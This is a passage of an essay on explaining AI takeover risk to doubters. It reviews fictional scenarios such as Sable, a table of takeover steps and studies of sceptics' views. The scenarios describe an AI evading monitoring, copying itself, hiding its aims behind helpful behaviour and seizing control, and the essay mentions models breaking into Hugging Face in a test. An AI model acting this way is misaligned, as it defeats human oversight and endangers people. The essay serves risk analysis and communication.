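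Scott Alexander summarises the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Sable's developers set it to work on hard mathematics problems, and while doing so it makes plans that their monitoring misses. It gets those plans into the version the company sells, steals a copy of itself and pays for computers with stolen cryptocurrency. It still needs people to maintain its data centres, so instead of killing everyone it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and, a month later, gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, people give Sable vast amounts of computing power and put AI to work across the economy. Eventually automated factories or nanotechnology, whichever comes first, allow Sable to manage without people.

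The takeover therefore doesn't depend on nanotechnology, but the book does discuss it. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* explains that the story's final chapter describes technology near the limits of physics, including artificial ribosomes and tiny molecular machines. A sceptic who reads that far may mistake these for the main argument, as many readers of *AGI Ruin* did with its nanobots.

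Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing than one, but they lacked the space. They sketch three other openings, including one in which progress stalls for years before somebody finds a better method, and one in which AI spreads slowly through the economy, without any breakthrough, until one day the AIs could win if they tried. They call the story they chose "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because real events are full of odd details that readers of fiction would not believe. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they made the events especially slow and easy to follow for the same reason.

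Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Soares failed to make the Sable story sound plausible. He complains that it starts with an invented technique that makes Sable suddenly much smarter, and that each dramatic twist after that gives readers another chance to say it sounds crazy. A 40-minute video version dealt with part of this problem. Among other changes, listed in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it removed abilities that current models lack, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more fundamentally that the book offers parables and fiction where readers would expect evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that the story only illustrates them. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the story gives sceptics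 who rejected those arguments no reason to change their minds.

Alexander prefers *AI 2027*, which he helped the AI Futures Project write. It came out in April 2025 and follows a fictional company as its AIs gradually take over AI research. He praises the story as boring, since companies release the AIs for the usual commercial reasons and people hand them the economy because it makes money. The story has two endings, one in which the AIs kill everyone and one in which people slow down and keep control. Kokotajlo, its lead author, wrote that the team was "highly uncertain" and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality".

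Because *AI 2027* contains dates and numbers, people can check it. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, something they had expected two years after publication would take about three. An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts cautioned that the figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that the speed-up AI had given its developers was only 17 per cent of the one predicted. But forecasters at FutureSearch who had thought the scenario far-fetched in 2025 wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

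Such checks give people a reason to take the scenario's writers seriously. Kokotajlo had already earned some trust with a 2021 post about the years up to 2026. Alexander says in *Introducing AI 2027* that the post reads like a slightly garbled history of what then happened. But good predictions about benchmarks and company revenue are only weak evidence that a takeover would succeed. A year in the title also encourages people to treat an illustration as a forecast. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its dates had changed.

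### Working out what could be built

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people who debate superintelligence should do more exploratory engineering, the method Drexler used in *Nanosystems*. It starts from Cotra's claim that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. This combines two claims, that AIs will soon be far better than human experts and that enough expert workers can develop almost anything quickly. Researchers have studied how good AIs might become but have rarely worked out how hard a particular technology would be to develop.

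Epoch AI proposes three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. The example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AIs can do. One might assume that each is as good as a human remote worker and runs on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, or specify how many there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
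3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The calculation is most useful if somebody then repeats it with different assumptions, for example with AIs that work a hundred times faster.

These steps would also suit a chip factory that runs without people, which is one of the hardest requirements for self-sufficiency. Suppose the factory has to make simple chips for a year with nobody inside, and a million AIs with expert skills are designing it in a country that helps them. A silicon wafer takes roughly three months to go through a modern factory. If the AIs need ten batches one after another, learning from each, the work will take two and a half years however fast they think. If they need only four tests of a month each, it will take four months. These numbers of tests are invented, but the two sides should discuss how many the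 AIs would need, because people who have started up chip factories know something about that, whereas nobody knows how clever a superintelligence would be.

The method has had some impressive successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. He used an equation that relates a rocket's change in speed to the speed of its exhaust:

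change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at the start ÷ mass at the end)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 tonnes at launch for each tonne that arrives. Gunpowder's exhaust speed is about 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would need to weigh about 12,000 tonnes for each tonne that arrives. Decades before anybody could build the engine, Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which fuels were worth trying.

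In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator. To do this, a satellite must orbit once a day, at a height of about 35,800 kilometres. From there it has a line of sight to about 163 degrees of the equator, so two satellites would leave gaps, but three can cover everywhere except the areas near the poles. The first such satellite was launched about 19 years later. Clarke was right that the system was possible, but he expected the satellites to be space stations with crews.

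Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to support its argument and that a list of failed attempts might look much worse. Two successes mean little unless we know whether they came from five proposals or five hundred. A fair test would take every serious proposal from some period, regardless of what happened later, and count how many worked. Even that would be difficult, because exploratory engineers claim only that something could be built, given enough resources. Nobody has built NASA's self-copying lunar factory, for example, but this doesn't show that nobody could. Because the method's failures are so hard to identify, its successes should count as weaker evidence that it works.

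Little existing work asks what difference a given number of AI workers would make. Epoch AI could find only one public example, Binder's solar power system. Economists have estimated what AI would do to GDP, but a growth rate doesn't show whether AIs could develop a particular weapon. Others have compared automated industry with fruit flies, which Epoch AI considers weak evidence because somebody else can always choose a different animal. The philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg came closer. They combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could launch a project within decades to colonise the entire reachable universe, but they didn't ask how the number of AI workers would affect this.

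Epoch AI uses a lower-bound argument to answer the usual objection that nobody can model a mind much cleverer than their own. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could too. If the expert-level AIs would probably fail, people can discuss which further abilities would let them succeed.

I think this is the best method for a technically minded sceptic, because they can check the numbers. It also partly answers a complaint from the host of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), who told Soares that climate scientists have data and models while people who worry about AI have only theoretical arguments. Soares replied that no meaningful statistics of that kind exist. He is right that there are none for the overall risk, but engineers can model how quickly solar panels or factories could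 multiply.

Calculations can't model a whole takeover the way they can model a solar panel, because people who discovered a hostile AI would try to defeat it, whereas sunlight doesn't react to the panel. A calculation may also rest on assumptions that hardly anybody expects to come true, as a commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* points out. That is acceptable when the aim is to find out what is possible, but the result is not a forecast.

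### An explanation for a doubter

The first column of this table is an explanation that takes about two minutes to say aloud. It doesn't depend on nanotechnology, engineered viruses or any other single technology. The other columns give the premise behind each sentence and an objection a listener may fairly raise.

| What to say | Premise | Fair objection |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose somebody builds an AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all thinking work, and suppose it acts against us. | None yet; this sets the question. | Nobody may ever build one, or it may never act this way. |
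| It would be software, so it could run as many copies of itself as it had computers for. | Software is easy to copy. | People own the computers and can turn them off. |
| It wouldn't need a body at first, because people who work only through computers already earn money, hire others and break into systems. | Thinking work can get physical work done. | Those people have legal identities, and often a state or a gang behind them. |
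| It might not even have to break in, since companies and governments give AI systems access and authority when they are useful. | People hand over control willingly. | They can limit what they hand over, or take it back. |
| If it planned well, it would behave helpfully until people could no longer stop it. | A capable planner can hide its aims. | It might slip up, and good behaviour can't count as evidence of bad intentions. |
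| For some time it would need human workers to keep the power on, so killing everyone early would be a mistake. | AI depends on human labour today. | Then the workers could cut the power. |
| But businesses already want to automate that work, and a very capable AI could help them do it. | Machines can learn most physical jobs. | Some jobs may take decades to automate. |
| Once its machines could build and repair more machines, it could produce far more than people who depended on human labour. | Automated industry can grow quickly. | Energy, materials and building times would slow it down. |
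| Even without such machines, it might govern through people whom it paid or threatened. | Rulers can depend on their subjects. | People might refuse together once they knew what was happening. |
| I can't say which methods it would use, just as I can't say how a chess champion would beat me. | An outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. | Chess is a closed game between equal sides. |
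| If one method failed, it could try another, provided it was still running. | There are several routes to power. | They may all fail for the same reason. |
| People could resist, perhaps with AIs of their own, and they would have a good chance if they noticed early. | A takeover is easiest to stop at the start. | If so, good monitoring might be enough. |
| If they noticed late, I think they would probably lose, and might never be able to reverse it. | A large enough lead is decisive. | Weaker sides have won many wars, and some countries have nuclear weapons. |
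| That might kill them, or it might leave them alive with no control over their future. | Losing control doesn't require extinction. | Some people might not mind a competent ruler. |
| I'm less sure how long each step would take than how it would end. | Timing is harder to predict than the result. | Timing may decide whether people can respond, so it affects the result too. |

The explanation leaves out an AI that keeps redesigning itself to become more intelligent, because many sceptics stop listening at that point. Soares told Clearer Thinking that self-improvement was "not central at all" to his argument. The explanation also leaves out why the AI would act against people. That is a good question, but it needs a separate answer, and an explainer who mixes it with the question of whether an AI could overpower people probably won't settle either.

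The table should also make it easier to concede a point. If a listener shows that some jobs would take decades to automate, the explainer can accept this and ask whether an AI could still govern through people in the meantime. Evidence that people would reliably notice early would weaken the explanation much more, because every route in the table needs time.

### Saying how sure one is

Words such as "could" and "may" are hard to interpret. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. "AI could kill everyone" is even vaguer, because it can mean either that the speaker expects this to happen or that they can't rule it out.

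Giving a number helps only if the listener knows what it refers to. Suppose an explainer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years, a 20 per cent chance that it then acts against people, and a 90 per cent chance that it wins if it does:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9 per cent

A listener who hears only "9 per cent" may think the explainer expects people to win the fight, while one who hears only "90 per cent" may think the explainer expects the world to end. Giving both numbers, with their conditions, avoids both mistakes.

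Explainers can also weaken their case by moving too quickly from how likely the threat is to how much it matters. Adler writes that even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of everyone dying would be an outlandish risk to tolerate if anything could be done about it. That is a strong argument for caution, but listeners may take it as an admission that the chance is tiny. Soares told Clearer Thinking that people often mishear him this way, although he considers superintelligence built with present methods a death sentence. But Adler, who takes the book's argument seriously, says most readers can't be expected to share its authors' certainty. Explainers who claim more confidence than they have will lose the listener as soon as one objection succeeds.

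Soares also described an interview in which Hinton put his personal estimate of the danger at around 50 per cent, but said he lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. Adjusting an estimate because other experts disagree is sensible, but a listener who hears only the lower figure can't tell how worried the speaker was to begin with. Giving both figures would be clearer: "My own estimate is about 50 per cent, but people I respect think it's much lower, so I'd act as if it were 20."

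## What studies show about changing sceptics' minds

In the two most thorough studies of this disagreement, people worried about AI argued with sceptics for months, and the two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict important events, ran both studies.

The first was a tournament held from June to October 2022 with 89 experts, on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. They made forecasts, explained them to one another and could then change them. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it about 0.4 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither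 side materially changed the other's views, even though the participants had four months and good incentives to share their best arguments.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked any time soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were. But the first finding has a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

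### Eight weeks of discussion

For the second study, in April and May 2023, FRI chose 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other members of the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The table gives each group's median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024).

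| Question | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that beats people at cognitive work in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

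The worried group's estimate fell by a fifth, but not much of the drop was due to the sceptics. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The two sides understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. They agreed that very capable AI was coming. According to FRI, they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in every relevant way, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The last two questions bear directly on whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity.

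The 0.12 per cent is less reassuring than it looks because FRI defined existential catastrophe narrowly. The definition required extinction, or a collapse of the population or the economy lasting a million years, so an AI that ruled over eight billion living people would not have counted. A sceptic could therefore give a tiny probability and still think disempowerment quite likely. Several sceptics also thought their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

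Deeper differences in how the two groups think seem to explain part of the gap. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

FRI asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by about 2030 that would change their minds. For any such question, a consistent forecaster's estimates must satisfy

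present estimate = (chance of the event × estimate if it happens) + (chance it doesn't × estimate if it doesn't)

In FRI's illustration, a sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks some event is 20 per cent likely. The event would raise the estimate to 3.37 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 0.41:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

Even an event that more than tripled this sceptic's estimate would leave it far below 25 per cent. One of the best real cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

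The sceptics generally said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The break-ins of 2026 were demonstrations of a related kind, so asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to test whether they meant it. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, so some of them may be waiting for one another.

### How the tournament forecasts have turned out

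The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that AI achieved.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
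| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more than the experts. But the experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts may simply have expected everything to change faster, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

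Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that trends would continue. FRI found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk. People who fear AI can fairly say that the superforecasters underestimated its progress, but not that accurate forecasters tend to share their fears.

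### What experts dispute

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) found some support for the common explanation that sceptical experts haven't read the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. Two-thirds were academics, and about a tenth worked on AI safety.

Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its owners can control, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. People in the other saw future AI as an agent that will come to want to preserve itself. Overall, 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn AIs off, while 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of those who doubt the worst outcomes, then, don't dismiss the subject.

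Sixty-three per cent of the experts knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the thesis about shared subgoals. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry seek them out. FRI's sceptics read the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their views, which is evidence that the first explanation is incomplete. Because Field's survey had a low response rate, it is also unclear how well his 111 respondents represent other experts.

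Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what experts say outside surveys. They used AI models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, mostly about science and technology. The models split each argument into premises, including unstated ones. The study then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, looking for the premises where each pair first diverged.

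| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how things work and what will happen, much as FRI's participants did. In the models' comparison of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both men treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of good AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure.

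The optimists' most common argument was that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another was that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. Someone can hold either view and still accept that a hostile superintelligence could win, so another account of factories and drones doesn't answer these objections.

Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. But the guests on one podcast are an unusual sample of experts, and speakers leave their values unstated more often than their other premises, so the models had to infer many of those values. The study may still have missed some conflicts over values.

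### Testing arguments on the public

In 2024, AI Impacts tested the arguments from its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on about 570 Americans in four polls, with 500 people in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the likelihood again.

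*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports that in the main poll 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent didn't change them. The average rose by only about 1.3 per cent. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it among the most compelling arguments, but it did little to raise their estimates, so a "compelling" rating probably didn't mean much.

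The arguments that did best described ordinary human activity getting out of control, for instance through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a hostile new agent came next, and expert opinion came last. But this ranking is weak evidence of which arguments persuade best, because only about 45 people read each of the 11 arguments. If a fifth of all Americans would raise their estimates after reading an argument, the share in a group of 45 could easily be anywhere from 8 to 32 per cent.

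Another problem with the result for expert opinion is that the argument included expert estimates of around 5 per cent, as one reader noticed. Half of the participants had initially put the risk at 11 per cent or more, so those estimates gave them a good reason to worry less.

A live event had a larger effect. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

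Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, but two people are too few to show this.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title, and half of them already put the risk at about 50 per cent or higher. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers nearly the same question, the median answer was 5 per cent. The Harvard study also had no control group, its speaker co-wrote it, and people may feel some pressure to agree after an hour of argument. It shows that sympathetic newcomers can change their views in an evening, but it provides little evidence about doubters.

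Moving people to act is a different aim, and talking about extinction seems to work badly for it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which in each set were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about existential risk did worst. Two of the organisations involved, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, run campaigns, so they had a practical interest in the answer.

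Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by the theory that people become defensive when something reminds them of death. Their test can't confirm that, because it recorded which messages people preferred but not why. It also didn't measure belief. Someone can think that AI might kill everyone and still find a message about their child's safety a better reason to sign a petition.

Critics also worry that stories about existential risk distract people from harms AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias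 and misinformation, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence that such stories don't distract individual readers, but it can't show whether they take up newspaper space or politicians' time that present harms would otherwise get.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed more minds

The best comparison between warnings and real incidents comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a message about AI. The first version said that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

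The second version replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants stopped seeing future dangers as implausible fearmongering, and many were horrified. Most participants had not heard of the incident before, so it changed their minds only when somebody used it as evidence in an argument.

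This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain the threat without a science-fiction story, but the evidence is weak. Engagious gives no sample size or figures for the effect. The second script also differed in other ways, including an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood, which may have made some doubters more receptive. Participants supported specific safety rules, such as making companies report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone who mainly wants such rules may not need to convince people that superintelligence is a threat.

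The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same members of its regular panel in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026 how much AI would change society by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers, which show how the panellists' expectations changed over a year of AI progress.

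| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, revised their forecasts the most. These figures measure how important people expect AI to be, not how dangerous, but they show that sceptical forecasters revised their views while AI was improving quickly.

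The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, was directly about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow up to 2030. The median was 10 per cent if progress was fast enough for AI to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how capable AI will become.

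The superforecasters thought smaller disasters were more likely than the experts or the public did. They gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

Both surveys closed before the Hugging Face incident came to light, so neither measured how the summer's events affected opinion. For now, the evidence that events persuade doubters better than arguments comes from Engagious's focus groups and from what FRI's sceptics said would change their minds.

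### Persuading people and informing them

A method can change people's minds without teaching them anything true. In 2025 the post *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* presented a chatbot that argues that AI is an existential risk. The person who shared it said it makes valid arguments but admitted that it invents links. A commenter asked whether the same approach could persuade people of false beliefs, such as that vaccines are dangerous. The worry is reasonable, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods for making chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

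The Hugging Face story could mislead people too. Someone who hears that an AI escaped and attacked a company, but not that this happened in a test with weakened safeguards, will probably be more frightened and less well informed.

Explainers who are honest about the best objections may also persuade fewer people on the spot. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under its arguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. But if an explainer leaves the objections out, listeners who first hear them from somebody else may feel deceived. These polls didn't follow people for long enough to find out whether that happens.

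FRI's eight-week project looks much more successful when judged by how well it informed people. Its sceptics and worried experts could accurately explain each other's arguments, and although they still disagreed, they knew what they disagreed about.

None of these studies isolated the claim that a superintelligence could win if it acted against humanity. AI Impacts came closest by asking people to suppose that somebody builds very advanced AI, but its question combined what the AI would want with what it could do. Suppose one person thinks such an AI has a 2 per cent chance of turning on people and would almost certainly win, while another thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of turning on them but only a 5 per cent chance of winning if it did. Both would answer about 2 per cent, although they hold nearly opposite views about its power.

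A better experiment would ask about that claim separately, and give different people a detailed scenario, a general argument, a warning from experts, a real incident or an unrelated text. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two versions, the usual rule of thumb is

people needed for each version ≈ 16 × (spread of answers ÷ difference to detect)²

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 400 people per version, or 2,000 in all. That is nine times as many readers per text as AI Impacts had, but far fewer people than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. The researchers could ask again a month later to see whether any change lasted. They could also have participants state the best objection to what they had read.
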